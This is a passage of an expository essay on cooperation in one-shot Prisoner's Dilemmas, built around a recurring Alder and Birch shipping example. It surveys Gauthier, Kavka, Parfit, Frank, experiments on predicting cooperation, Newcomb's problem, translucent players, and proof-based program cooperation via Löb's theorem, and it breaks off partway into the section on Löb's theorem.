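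An obvious but circular repair is to define a constrained maximiser as an agent that cooperates with any other constrained maximiser, whatever it expects that agent to do. Two transparent agents of this kind would cooperate, but nobody can apply the definition without already knowing which agents are constrained maximisers. Tennenholtz's program avoids this problem by comparing its own text with the other program's, but people have no text to compare.

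Richmond Campbell, whose proposal Mintoff discusses, looked for another property to identify the right partners. One of his suggestions was a readiness to return cooperation when moving second. Suppose Birch would ship on Tuesday if Alder's crate had arrived on Monday. This fact about Birch does not depend on what Birch expects anyone to do when both decide at once. Alder can adopt a rule of shipping to any partner that has this property, provided Alder has it too. This removes the circularity, but Alder now has to know what Birch would do in a situation that may never arise.

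Agents also differ in the terms they will accept. Suppose Alder offers Birch a lottery with a 40% chance that both institutes ship and a 60% chance that only Birch ships. Alder would get 2.6 on average and Birch 0.2. Gauthier calls an agent *broadly compliant* if it accepts any arrangement that leaves it better off than no arrangement, and *narrowly compliant* if it insists on at least a fair share. He argued for narrow compliance, because a broadly compliant agent invites offers like Alder's.

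Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman objected that an agent who refuses unfair offers bears the whole loss from refusing, while everyone benefits if refusals discourage such offers. Koons shows that the choice between narrow and broad compliance can itself be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent does better by accepting whatever it can get, but all are worse off when everyone does so.

Koons's solution is for agents to refuse to deal with people who accept unfair terms, with people who deal with them, and so on without end. He avoids circularity by building this disposition in levels. At the bottom level an agent refuses unfair terms, and at each higher level it also refuses partners who lack the disposition one level down. The full disposition includes every level. If enough people have it, nobody gains by relaxing it. But it requires far more visibility than Gauthier's argument did, because Alder must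 find out whom else Birch would deal with and on what terms.

### Whether a rational disposition makes its acts rational

Suppose the disposition does benefit the agent. Gauthier's remaining step, as MacIntosh describes it in *Two Gauthiers?*, is that once an agent has rationally acquired the disposition, acting on it is rational. This is the most disputed part of the argument. By the morning of the exchange, Birch has already read Alder's character and decided what to do. Alder's disposition can do no more good, and shipping will now lower Alder's payoff by 1.

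The philosopher Gregory Kavka isolated this problem in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A machine will read your brain at midnight, and if you have the intention, the money will be in your account the next morning, hours before you are due to drink. You keep the money even if you don't drink. The rules forbid you to make a side bet, hire someone to force you, or have a hypnotist implant the intention.

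Kavka concluded that you probably cannot intend to drink, even though $1 million would more than make up for a day's illness. An intention depends on your reasons for the act, not on the rewards of having the intention. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that, so you will have no reason to drink. If Kavka is right, Alder cannot acquire a cooperative disposition merely because having it would be beneficial. A rational Alder foresees that it will keep its instrument in the morning, so Birch finds no disposition it can rely on when it inspects Alder closely.

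Derek Parfit attacked the step differently in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He was willing to suppose that a person can acquire the useful disposition, but denied that this makes acting on it rational. In a case he took from Schelling, a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. He begs the robber to go ahead, and the robber, seeing that no threat can move him, has nothing to gain by carrying one out. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man says and does under its influence is still irrational, a combination Parfit called rational irrationality. Similarly, Alder might do well to become the kind of institute that ships, even though shipping would be a mistake each time.

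Gauthier replied that Parfit applies the test of rationality to the wrong thing. He argued that an agent should maximise the payoff from its way of choosing, and that an individual choice is rational if it expresses the best way of choosing. Alder ends up with $2 million while a straightforward maximiser, whom nobody trusts, gets nothing, even though the maximiser may call Alder irrational for giving up the last $1 million.

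This reply seems to justify too much. A government might benefit from being disposed to retaliate against a nuclear attack, since the disposition may prevent one. If an attack comes anyway, retaliation would kill millions of people and protect nobody. In 1984 Gauthier accepted that carrying out such a threat could be rational. Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, he withdrew this and proposed a stricter test. An agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never made the plan. Alder passes when it ships to a cooperative Birch, because it gets 2 and would have got 0 without the plan. Someone who drinks the toxin also passes, because they end up $1 million richer and are ill for only a day. A government whose threat has failed does not pass, because retaliating would not leave it better off than if it had never made the threat.

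The stricter test gives more sensible answers, but it does not remove Parfit's objection. By the morning of the exchange, Alder can no longer choose never to have had the disposition. It can choose only between 2 and 3, and Gauthier has to explain why Alder should take into account the 0 it would have got without the disposition. In *Twenty-Five On* (2013), Gauthier gave up describing cooperation as constrained maximisation.

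Birch cares more about whether Alder will ship than about what to call the act. If Alder will ship and Birch can tell, the exchange succeeds even if philosophers regard shipping as a mistake. But if Alder's managers find Parfit convincing, they may not ship. An agent that reconsiders its reasons at the last moment, and reasons well, may abandon the disposition that the other party relied on.

An agent could avoid the dispute by changing what it wants. Koons mentions that an agent could approximate Gauthier's constraint by coming to regard a deliberate breach as the worst possible outcome. Shipping would then be rational in the ordinary sense. The table would no longer describe a Prisoner's Dilemma, just as it doesn't for people who dislike unequal payoffs, but these agents would have changed their own preferences for selfish reasons.

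### The advantage of a faked disposition

A cheat that passes for a constrained maximiser gets 3 from each partner it fools, while a real one gets only 2 from each partner it finds. In the formula, a perfect imitation makes *q* equal to *p*. Their ratio is then 1, which is below 1.5, so constrained maximisation loses at every value of *r*. In Koons's account, the argument depends entirely on people being more likely to take you for a constrained maximiser if you are one.

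Gauthier answered that constrained maximisers must cultivate the ability to detect cheats or lose the benefit of their disposition. But cheats have just as much reason to practise deception, and the theory of rational choice does not determine which side will win. The hardest cheat to detect may be one who is not pretending. Someone who keeps every agreement worth less than $500,000 but would break one for $1 million behaves exactly like an honest person until a large enough temptation arrives, and may not know before then that they would give in to it.

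### Emotions as the binding device

The economist Robert Frank gave a reason why honest people might keep their advantage. He proposed in a 1987 paper, and at greater length in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), that emotions bind people where calculation cannot. Suppose Alder's director would feel guilty about keeping the instrument after Birch had shipped, and that the guilt is as unpleasant as losing *g* million dollars. Cheating is then worth 3 - *g* million dollars to the director, who prefers to ship if *g* is above 1. Unlike a resolution made the night before, guilt still gives the director an ordinary motive in the morning to do what the disposition requires, so the toxin puzzle does not arise.

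Guilt of this kind gives the director no reason to ship if Birch is going to keep, so the director still needs to know what Birch will do. Frank argued that feelings show in ways people control poorly, such as blushing, tone of voice and movements of the small facial muscles. A calculating person can say what someone prone to guilt would say, but has trouble producing these signs without the feeling. Faking is possible, but Frank's theory requires only that it be hard enough to keep *p* well above *q*.

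Frank did not expect honest people to take over completely, because studying a partner takes effort. Suppose 90% of people are honest. An honest person who trusts everybody gets 1.7 on average, and one who first finds out whom to trust gets 1.8 minus the effort of finding out, measured in the same units. If that effort is more than 0.1, it is better not to look. Cheats can then pass unnoticed, and their numbers grow. When they reach 30%, finding out adds 0.3, and if this exceeds the effort, honest people start looking again and the cheats do badly. Frank therefore predicted a lasting mixture of the two types.

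Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, develop Frank's idea as a theory of human evolution. They argue that commitment is a separate mechanism for cooperation, one that doesn't need any of biology's usual explanations: repeated encounters, relatedness or other population structure, and partner choice. An unselfish act lowers the fitness of the individual who performs it, but being committed to act unselfishly can raise it, because others, pursuing their own interests, treat a committed individual differently.

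They recommend studying games in which players move one after the other. If Alder decides on Monday and Birch on Tuesday, for example, only Birch has to be bound, so Birch gains from a visible conscience even if nobody else in the population has one. When both decide at once, an honest agent gains nothing until it meets another. The sequential game therefore removes much of the problem facing the first few honest agents, at least where dispositions are easy to see. Where they are hard to see, Alder should still ship only if it thinks Birch is at least one-third likely to return the favour, and if honesty is rare, Alder needs strong evidence to reach that threshold.

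Commitment can also make people nastier. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. Someone known to be vengeful will reject a small offer and so tends to receive a larger one, which leaves less for the proposer. Akdeniz and van Veelen think the theory is stronger for predicting anger and vengefulness as well as honesty, since people have all three. They add that evolution can favour commitments that harm the common good.

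### Whether strangers can tell who will cooperate

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested directly whether dispositions are visible in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). They put 99 students who did not know one another into groups of three, explained the Prisoner's Dilemma to them, and let each group talk for 30 minutes. Each student then played once with each of the other two and predicted what each would do. A lone defector earned $3, two cooperators earned $2 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a lone cooperator earned nothing. The experimenters did not reveal who had chosen what.

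Students cooperated about 74% of the time. Of the partners they expected to cooperate, 81% did, and of those they expected to defect, 57% did, more than twice the overall defection rate of 26%. So the students had learned something about their partners in half an hour. But their predictions were right about 76% of the time overall, and predicting cooperation for everyone would have been right 74% of the time.

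Those percentages allow a rough test of Gauthier's condition. They imply that students expected cooperation from about 89% of the people who went on to cooperate and about 60% of those who went on to defect. Suppose that every cooperator was a constrained maximiser acting on such judgements and, generously, that recognition between two of them was always mutual. Then *p* is 0.89, *q* is 0.60, and their ratio is about 1.5. With 74% of the population constrained, the standard payoffs require a ratio of about 1.7, and the payoffs the students actually faced require about 2.4. On these figures, a cheat would have done better than an honest student. The test is only suggestive, because the students may have cooperated for reasons unrelated to constrained maximisation, and outside the experiment they could have walked away from partners they distrusted. Even so, judging people better than chance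 is not enough to make honesty the better strategy.

Overall, later studies found a smaller effect. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay ran three new experiments for *We can see inside*, reanalysed one from 2002 by Jeannette Brosig, and combined these with the 1993 study and one other. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio: the odds that a judge predicts cooperation from someone who will cooperate, divided by the odds that the judge predicts it from someone who will defect. A ratio of 1 means the judge cannot tell cooperators from defectors. The 1993 figures give a ratio of about 5.5.

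| Study | Participants | Conversation beforehand | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 10 minutes, in pairs | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 25 minutes, in groups of three or four | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | 30 minutes, in groups of three | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | 10 to 20 minutes, in pairs or threes | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |
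| All six studies combined | 702 | 10 to 30 minutes | 2.19 (1.34 to 3.57) |

At the combined ratio of 2.19, judges who trust 80% of eventual cooperators will also trust about 65% of eventual defectors, so *p*/*q* is about 1.2. They could raise *p*/*q* by trusting only people they feel very sure about, but they would then turn away many honest partners. The participants instead tended to predict cooperation too often.

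The results varied widely between studies. Sparks and colleagues note that the one study with no sign of accuracy had the largest groups, which may have given each person less chance to study the others. It is unclear whether already knowing someone helps. The few acquainted players in Brosig's experiment predicted each other perfectly, while those in study 1 did no better than chance. The games also may not have been entirely one-shot. In study 3 players learned what their partners had done, and in the others, students who had just spent half an hour talking to people from their own university may have felt they could meet again.

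All six studies announced the game before the conversation. The evidence that Sparks and colleagues review suggests that predictions are less accurate when the game comes as a surprise, even though advance notice gives defectors a reason to act friendly. Predictions also seem to be less accurate when the judge sees the person only on video. One of the papers they cite is *Defectors cannot be detected during "small talk" with strangers*, by Joseph Manson, Matthew Gervais and Michelle Kline (2013). Sparks and colleagues suggest that people may learn less about each other in such encounters, or that they may pay attention to other qualities when they don't expect a dilemma.

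When the game is announced, people can also ask each other directly what they intend to do. A few participants said that they would defect, and their partners always believed them and were right. The researchers left these cases out so as not to inflate the accuracy. For Alder and Birch, this suggests that an inspection with a declared purpose may reveal more than casual contact, even though it gives the other side time to prepare.

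### Promises in one-shot games

In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested whether people keep promises that a selfish player would break. In their game, the first player can either end the game, leaving both players with $5, or trust the second. If trusted, the second player can either take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives the first player $12 five times out of six and otherwise nothing. A first player who gets nothing therefore cannot be sure that the second took the $14. The players were anonymous and played only once.

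Without messages, 56% of first players trusted their partners and 44% of second players chose to roll the die. When second players could first send a written message, the figures rose to 74% and 67%, even though a false message carried no penalty. About a third of second players still took the $14.

Charness and Dufwenberg attributed this to guilt. A promise raises the other person's expectations, and the promiser would feel bad about disappointing them. This fits Frank's theory well. Christoph Vanberg challenged the explanation in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) by giving some players new partners after they had exchanged messages. A player could see whether the new partner had received a promise from somebody else. Partners who had received one expected better treatment, but players treated them no better than partners who had received none. People seemed to care much more about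 keeping their own word than about meeting expectations created by someone else's. If so, a promise from Alder's director may do little to bind whoever is in charge when the crate is due to leave.

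## Prediction: when expecting cooperation is a reason to cooperate

A non-binding promise can still be good evidence of what the promiser will do. If Alder's director has a long record of doing what she says, Birch can be fairly confident that Alder's crate will arrive. Whether this expectation gives an institute a reason to send its own crate depends on how the two decisions are connected.

Let *s* be Alder's estimate of the probability that Birch will ship if Alder ships, and *k* its estimate of the probability that Birch will ship if Alder keeps. With the standard payoffs, Alder expects 3*s* - 1 from shipping and 3*k* from keeping, so shipping is better if

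*s* - *k* > 1/3.

If nothing connects the two decisions, *s* equals *k*, and a confident forecast only makes defection more tempting, as in the original case for defection. Alder has a reason to ship only if its estimate of Birch's choice depends on what Alder itself chooses. That could happen because Birch detects what Alder has decided, because the two institutes reason alike, or because the forecast itself changes what they do.

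### When the other side detects the choice

Suppose Birch learns something about Alder's decision before its own crate is due to leave, and ships only if it concludes that Alder is shipping. If Birch is right with probability *c* whatever Alder decides, then *s* is *c* and *k* is 1 - *c*. The condition becomes 2*c* - 1 > 1/3, so Alder should ship if Birch's accuracy is above two thirds. At 90% accuracy, Alder expects 1.7 from shipping and 0.3 from keeping, compared with 0.8 and 1.2 at 60%.

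If Birch judges shippers and keepers with different accuracy, the average of its two accuracy rates must exceed two thirds. The overall share of correct forecasts is a different measure, and it can be high even if Birch always expects cooperation and never identifies a defector. If Birch judged Alder as accurately as the students in the 1993 experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan judged one another, and acted on its judgement, the gap between *s* and *k* would be about 0.29, just short of the one third needed.

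Alder also has to believe that Birch will cooperate in return. If Birch predicted perfectly but cared only about maximising its payoff, it would keep its instrument after detecting that Alder is shipping. Accurate prediction therefore helps only if some commitment or disposition makes Birch reciprocate.

### When the two sides reason alike

Now suppose that neither institute can detect anything, but their directors trained together, use the same decision manual and face the same payoffs. Alder's decision does not affect Birch's, but it is evidence about what Birch decides. If the manual leads Alder's director to ship, it has probably led Birch's director to ship too.

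The philosopher David Lewis connected this case to Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, which you may take or leave. You also receive an opaque box, which contains $1 million if a reliable predictor predicted that you would leave the thousand, and nothing otherwise. People who leave the thousand usually get the million. But nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box, so taking the thousand seems to make you $1,000 richer either way.

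Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, rewrote the dilemma so that each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. If both leave it, they get $1 million each. If both take it, they get $1,000 each. If only one takes it, he gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The remaining difference from Newcomb's problem is that each prisoner's million depends on what the other prisoner does, rather than on a prediction of his own choice.

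Lewis argued that this difference is not essential. The prediction need not come before your choice, as long as your choice cannot affect it, and nobody has to believe it or even make it. Your million only has to depend on some process whose outcome could justify a prediction about you, such as putting a replica of you in the same situation and seeing what it does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most readily available replica of you is the other prisoner.

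Even with a poor replica, leaving the small prize can have the higher expected value. It does so when the average reliability of the process is above (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. In Lewis's example that threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. For Alder, keeping its instrument is worth 1 and receiving Birch's is worth 3, so *r* is one third and the threshold is two thirds. The threshold is the same when Birch detects Alder's choice, because the calculation depends only on *s* and *k*, not on why they differ. Below the threshold, Lewis says, every conception of rationality recommends defection. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, maintained that only some Prisoner's Dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems.

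Douglas Hofstadter argued that players who reason alike should cooperate. He called players *superrational* if they take it for granted that other rational players will reason as they do (Hofstadter 1983, *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*). If Alder and Birch must reach the same answer, either both ship or both keep. Each does better if both ship, so a superrational institute ships. The essay *Hofstadter's Superrationality* quotes his denial that this involves "any mystical kind of causality". On his view, reasoning that leads one rational thinker to cooperate will lead the others to cooperate too, just as two people who add the same column of figures correctly will get the same total.

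The comparison with arithmetic also exposes a weakness. If the correct answer is to defect, all perfect reasoners will defect, and they will be just as alike. Similarity rules out the outcomes in which only one institute ships, but it does not show that Alder can choose between the other two.

Lewis would have defected no matter how similar the prisoners were or how sure they were of deciding alike. He accepted that people who cooperate with a like-minded partner can justifiably expect cooperation in return. But neither prisoner's choice affects the other's, so each is better off defecting. Philosophers call this view *causal decision theory*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperation between twins as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that one twin's cooperation is a good sign that the other will cooperate, but does not cause it. A causal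 decision theorist would replace *s* and *k* with probabilities that reflect only what Alder's choice can cause. Alder's choice cannot affect what Birch does, so the two probabilities are equal and Alder keeps its instrument.

Leslie (1991) thought that Lewis had failed to accept the force of his own points. Leslie imagined a universe whose two halves contain exact doubles. If you throw a stone at a bird in your half, your double does the same in the other. Leslie said that you "quasi-cause" your double's throw, which is not real causation but guarantees the result just as well. Hurley (1991), in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, argued that cooperation is attractive because the two players together have the causal power to bring about an agreed outcome, not because one player's choice provides evidence about the other's.

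Neither proposal helps Alder and Birch much. Leslie's guarantee requires a perfect double, and two institutes with the same manual but different staff are far from being perfect doubles. Hurley's collective power belongs to the institutes jointly, but on the morning of the exchange Alder controls only one of the crates.

Inspection can also weaken the argument from similarity, which depends on each side remaining uncertain about the other's choice. If Alder learns only that Birch uses the same manual, Alder's own decision becomes better evidence about Birch's. But if Alder learns what Birch has decided, its own decision is no further evidence, *s* and *k* become equal, and even someone who rejects causal decision theory should tell Alder to keep its instrument.

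### When the prediction brings about the act

The sociologist Robert Merton described the *self-fulfilling prophecy* in 1948. In his best-known example, a sound bank fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it will fail. Critch and colleagues cite Merton along with later research on how teachers' expectations affect their students' performance and how investors may bring about currency crises by expecting them.

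The prediction of a bank run fulfils itself because a depositor who expects others to withdraw does best to withdraw too. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an institute does best to keep even if it expects the other to ship. Among ordinary maximisers, then, a prediction that both will keep comes true, but a prediction that both will ship defeats itself because each responds by keeping.

The hopeful prediction can fulfil itself only if each institute already ships when it expects the other to ship. Gauthier's constrained maximisers behave this way. So do the programs that Critch and colleagues call DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), which cooperate only after proving that the other side will. But if two constrained maximisers expect each other to keep, both will keep, and that prediction will also come true. Each side therefore needs a reason to believe the hopeful prediction before acting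 on it. For programs that search for proofs, Löb's theorem can provide one.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a prediction had any effect. Critch and colleagues quote the economist Paul Krugman, who doubted that the currency crises of the 1990s were as strong evidence of self-fulfilling crises as some researchers had claimed. He thought it very difficult to distinguish crises that need not have happened from those that reasonable worries about the future had made inevitable. Similarly, two institutions that publicly predict their own cooperation and then cooperate might have cooperated anyway.

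### Players who think a change of plan may show

Game theorists usually assume that players are *opaque*, meaning that if one player switches strategy, the others keep theirs. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) drops this assumption. It describes two large firms that must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward, and being sued brings a much larger loss. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. If a firm believes that its rival would respond to a leak by suing too, it should not sue whenever the chance of a leak multiplied by the loss from being sued exceeds the reward. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might therefore benefit from spying on each other.

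Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, allow for doubt about whether the other player was going to cooperate in the first place. Suppose Alder intends to ship and believes with probability *b* that Birch will ship. Alder also thinks that if it switched to keeping, Birch would notice with probability *a* and would then keep too. In the earlier notation, *s* is *b*, and *k* is (1 - *a*)*b*, because Birch ships to a defecting Alder only if it was going to ship and fails to notice the switch. The difference between them is *ab*, so shipping is at least as good as keeping if

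*ab* ≥ 1/3.

| Chance that Birch notices a switch (*a*) | Lowest belief in Birch's cooperation (*b*) at which Alder should ship |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 |
| Below 0.33 | None |

Unlike in the original dilemma, Alder now has more reason to cooperate the more confident it is that Birch will cooperate. Alder could lose a lot by provoking Birch if Birch was going to ship its instrument, but would lose nothing if Birch was going to keep it anyway.

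The formula leaves out false alarms. If Birch wrongly concluded with probability *f* that a loyal Alder had switched, *s* would fall to *b*(1 - *f*) and the condition would become *b*(*a* - *f*) ≥ 1/3. If Birch noticed 80% of real switches but also wrongly concluded half the time that a loyal Alder had switched, Alder would have no reason to ship, even if it were sure of Birch's good intentions.

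The result depends on *counterfactual beliefs*, which are beliefs about what would happen if one acted differently. In ordinary game theory, Alder evaluates all its options using the same beliefs about Birch. Here it evaluates shipping its instrument using what it expects Birch to do if it sticks to its plan, and evaluates keeping the instrument using what it expects Birch to do if it abandons the plan. Alder must start out intending to ship, and must believe that Birch could notice a change of plan in time to react and would then keep its own instrument. Capraro and Halpern stress that whether Alder's choice is rational depends only on these beliefs, not on how Birch actually responds.

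They offer this to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments, where nobody can see a change of plan. People may carry over beliefs from everyday life, in which a guilty face or a leak can give them away. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in a later version of *Translucent Players*, cite research by Thomas Gilovich and others in which liars overestimated how easily people could detect their lies. As evidence that people intend to cooperate by default, they cite experiments in which players who had to decide quickly cooperated more, on average, than players who had to wait.

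The model also fits a 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. According to Capraro and Halpern, 90% of players defected when they knew the other player's choice, but only 63% did when they did not. A player who already knows the other's choice cannot believe that switching would change it. But the evidence for the model is still indirect. Capraro and Halpern concede that the beliefs are arguably out of place in the laboratory and that nobody had yet measured *a*. They also found that one rival theory, in which players care about the total payoff and about whoever gets least, predicts the same broad patterns of cooperation in social dilemmas.

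Alder needs a real chance of detection, and a habit of feeling watched is not enough. Suppose its board votes on Friday to ship, and any contrary vote would have had a 50% chance of leaking over the weekend. If the director can still telephone the carrier on Monday morning and cancel the shipment, that leak does not make *a* one half. The relevant chance is that Birch would detect the last change Alder could make, which may be close to zero for a quiet telephone call.

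Halpern and Pass also ask which choices remain rational if counterfactual beliefs can be anything. A choice is then irrational only if its best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of some alternative. Alder could get 2 by shipping and as little as 0 by keeping, so shipping passes this test. Keeping passes too, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so translucency permits cooperation but doesn't ensure it. It does rule out an equilibrium in which only one institute ships, because that institute gets -1 and would get at least 0 by keeping.

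Critch and colleagues object that results about translucent players assume common knowledge that the players are rational and would still be rational if someone changed strategy. They argue that this assumption may be unrealistic for present-day institutions. The objection applies to the equilibrium results but not to the condition on *a* and *b*, because Alder can estimate *b* from past experience of similar institutes, without assuming that Birch is rational or knows anything about Alder's reasoning.

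### Committing only when unsure

A good forecast can save the cost of a commitment. Suppose Alder is willing to ship to a partner it trusts, and escrow guaranteeing both shipments would cost it $600,000. Alder gets 1.4 with escrow and expects 3*y* - 1 from shipping without it, where *y* is its confidence that Birch will ship. Alder should therefore pay for escrow if *y* is below 0.8 and rely on its forecast if *y* is higher.

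*Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* (Han, Santos and colleagues, 2015) studies a strategy of this kind in a simulated population whose members tend to imitate whoever earns more. A player using the strategy first guesses whether the other player intends to cooperate. If confidence in the guess is above a set threshold, the player cooperates when expecting cooperation and defects when expecting defection. Otherwise the player pays to propose a commitment, under which anyone who accepts and then defects owes compensation. The player cooperates if the other accepts and refuses to play if the other declines.

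This strategy competed with five others. Some players always cooperated, some always defected, and some always proposed a commitment. "Fake committers" accepted commitments and then defected. "Free-riders" cooperated if somebody else paid to arrange a commitment, and otherwise defected.

For a wide range of thresholds, the population spent most of its time with everyone guessing first and proposing a commitment only when unsure. When the threshold was low, players trusted poor guesses and exploitative strategies took over. When it was very high, players paid for commitments they did not need. Guessing first improved cooperation most where commitments alone worked badly, either because they were expensive to arrange, which favours free-riders, or because the compensation was too small, which favours fake committers. Players could use a lower threshold when their guesses were more accurate.

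Part of this result follows from the model's assumptions. Han and colleagues assume that the chance of a correct guess is proportional to the player's confidence, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A player with a low confidence threshold therefore acts on many guesses that are worse than a coin toss. The six strategies also do not include a player who guesses well and then defects against anyone likely to cooperate, as the dominance argument implies a player should. The simulations support using forecasts to decide when a commitment is worth arranging, but they do not test whether a confident forecast gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

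### Whether a Nash equilibrium already requires transparency

Critch and colleagues argue that the transparency needed for cooperation may be less unusual than it seems, because players often need some of it to reach a Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game. Suppose a mediator recommends an equilibrium to Alder and Birch. Neither has a reason to deviate if the other complies, but Alder cannot infer from this that Birch will comply. Birch might doubt Alder and choose something safer, which might change Alder's best reply, and Birch might anticipate that change. Further discussion could lead them to the recommended equilibrium, a different one, or no settled expectation.

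If the discussion settles, each institute understands the other well enough to predict its choice. Critch and colleagues suggest that the institutes could use that understanding to do better. They could adopt cooperative commitments that a cheat cannot exploit, and reveal these to each other as they would otherwise have revealed their plans.

The argument suits coordination games better than the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Alder and Birch only had to choose the same file format, and either of two formats would do, each would need to predict the other's choice. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma, two institutes that know only their own payoffs will both defect, so they may have no mutual understanding they could use to cooperate.

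Even when players need to predict each other, they may not learn much about how the other side decides. The economist Hervé Moulin, whom Critch and colleagues quote, says players can acquire consistent beliefs by communicating or by observing past outcomes. A driver who has seen everyone keep to the left can predict what the next car will do without knowing how its driver thinks. But to rely on a conditional commitment, Alder has to know what Birch would do if Alder's rule were different, which Birch's past behaviour may never have shown.

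Birch also has more reason to lie about a commitment than about a file format. In the format game, both sides want Alder's prediction to be correct, so a telephone call is enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Birch gets 3 if Alder believes a false commitment and ships. Evidence that is good enough for coordinating plans may therefore be much too weak to show that a commitment is real.

The proposal is more convincing for parties that are already examining each other in detail for some other reason, such as two firms preparing to merge. They could add a conditional rule to what they show each other with little extra effort. Critch and colleagues claim only that such opportunities might often exist, and they have in mind institutions and software that can change their own structure. They suggest a rule of cooperating after establishing that the other side will cooperate. If Alder and Birch both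 adopt this rule, each has to establish what the other will do while the other is still trying to establish the same about it.

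## Proofs of cooperation that make themselves true

Computer programs that can read each other's code can look for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) described programs that cooperate when they find such a proof. It used provability logic, which studies what a proof system can prove about its own proofs. The programs could search through proofs of any length, so no real computer could run them. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016; final version 2019) extended the approach to programs that consider only proofs up to a fixed length.

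### DUPOC and CUPOD

A program is a text with exact rules, so "this program will cooperate when it reads that one" is a mathematical statement, as definite as a statement about prime numbers. A proof of the statement is also a text, and a simple routine can check whether each line follows from earlier ones. A program can therefore look for a proof by going through every text up to some length and checking each in turn. Let *k* be that length in characters. Critch and colleagues define DUPOC(*k*), short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", as follows:

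```
DUPOC(k), on reading the opponent's code:
    search all texts of up to k characters for a proof
        that the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k)
    if the search finds a proof, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

CUPOD(*k*), short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", is its mirror image:

```
CUPOD(k), on reading the opponent's code:
    search all texts of up to k characters for a proof
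        that the opponent defects against CUPOD(k)
    if the search finds a proof, defect
    otherwise, cooperate
```

The limit ensures that every search ends, and the program must then act even if it has found no proof. CUPOD(10) cooperates with an opponent that always defects, because ten characters are too few to prove anything about it, while CUPOD(1,000,000,000) defects. Critch and colleagues think a hardworking undergraduate could probably write out the necessary proof by hand, and that it should take no more than a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages.

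If the proof system is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate. With the standard payoffs, it therefore never gets -1. Soundness also ensures that CUPOD never exploits a cooperator, because it defects only after finding a proof that its opponent will defect. It therefore never gets 3. Both results hold for every *k* and every opponent that runs the code it has shown.

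CUPOD(10) loses its instrument to an opponent that always defects. DUPOC(10) keeps its instrument even against a program that always cooperates, because it cannot prove in ten characters that the program will cooperate.

### Why two DUPOCs seem bound to defect

Suppose Alder and Birch both submit DUPOC(*k*), with a very large *k*. Each copy will cooperate only if it finds a proof that the other will. Proving that Birch's copy cooperates therefore seems to require proving that it finds a proof about Alder's copy, which requires proving that Alder's copy finds a proof about Birch's, and so on. If so, both searches would fail, because no text of *k* characters can contain an endless series of nested proofs, and both programs would defect.

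Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, who had around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% concluded that the search would run out and the program would defect. Critch had earlier asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none gave a correct answer with a valid argument. He also got it wrong at first. Some people predicted cooperation because it would be better for both programs. That reasoning fails for two CUPODs, which would also do better by cooperating but defect.

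Whether the two copies cooperate has a definite answer, because a program with fixed code and a fixed input can do only one thing. Either a proof of at most *k* characters exists or it does not, and this is a matter of arithmetic, like whether a certain large number is prime. Both outcomes can still seem consistent with the rule, since each copy has found its proof if they cooperate and neither has if they defect. Gauthier's constrained maximisers did have this problem, because two of them could both ship or both keep and still act in character.

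### Löb's theorem

The proof exists when *k* is large enough, so both programs cooperate. This is because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system proves that a statement is true if it is provable in that system, then the system also proves the statement.

To write this in symbols, let ⊢ *A* mean that the proof system proves *A*. The expression □*A* is a sentence within the system, and it means that *A* has a proof. Löb's theorem is then:

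if ⊢ □*C* → *C*, then ⊢ *C*.

A sound system can prove □*A* → *A* only for statements *A* that it can prove anyway, though one might expect it to do so for every statement. Critch uses the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers, to show why. If the system could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, it is true", then by Löb's theorem it could prove the Riemann hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis is false.

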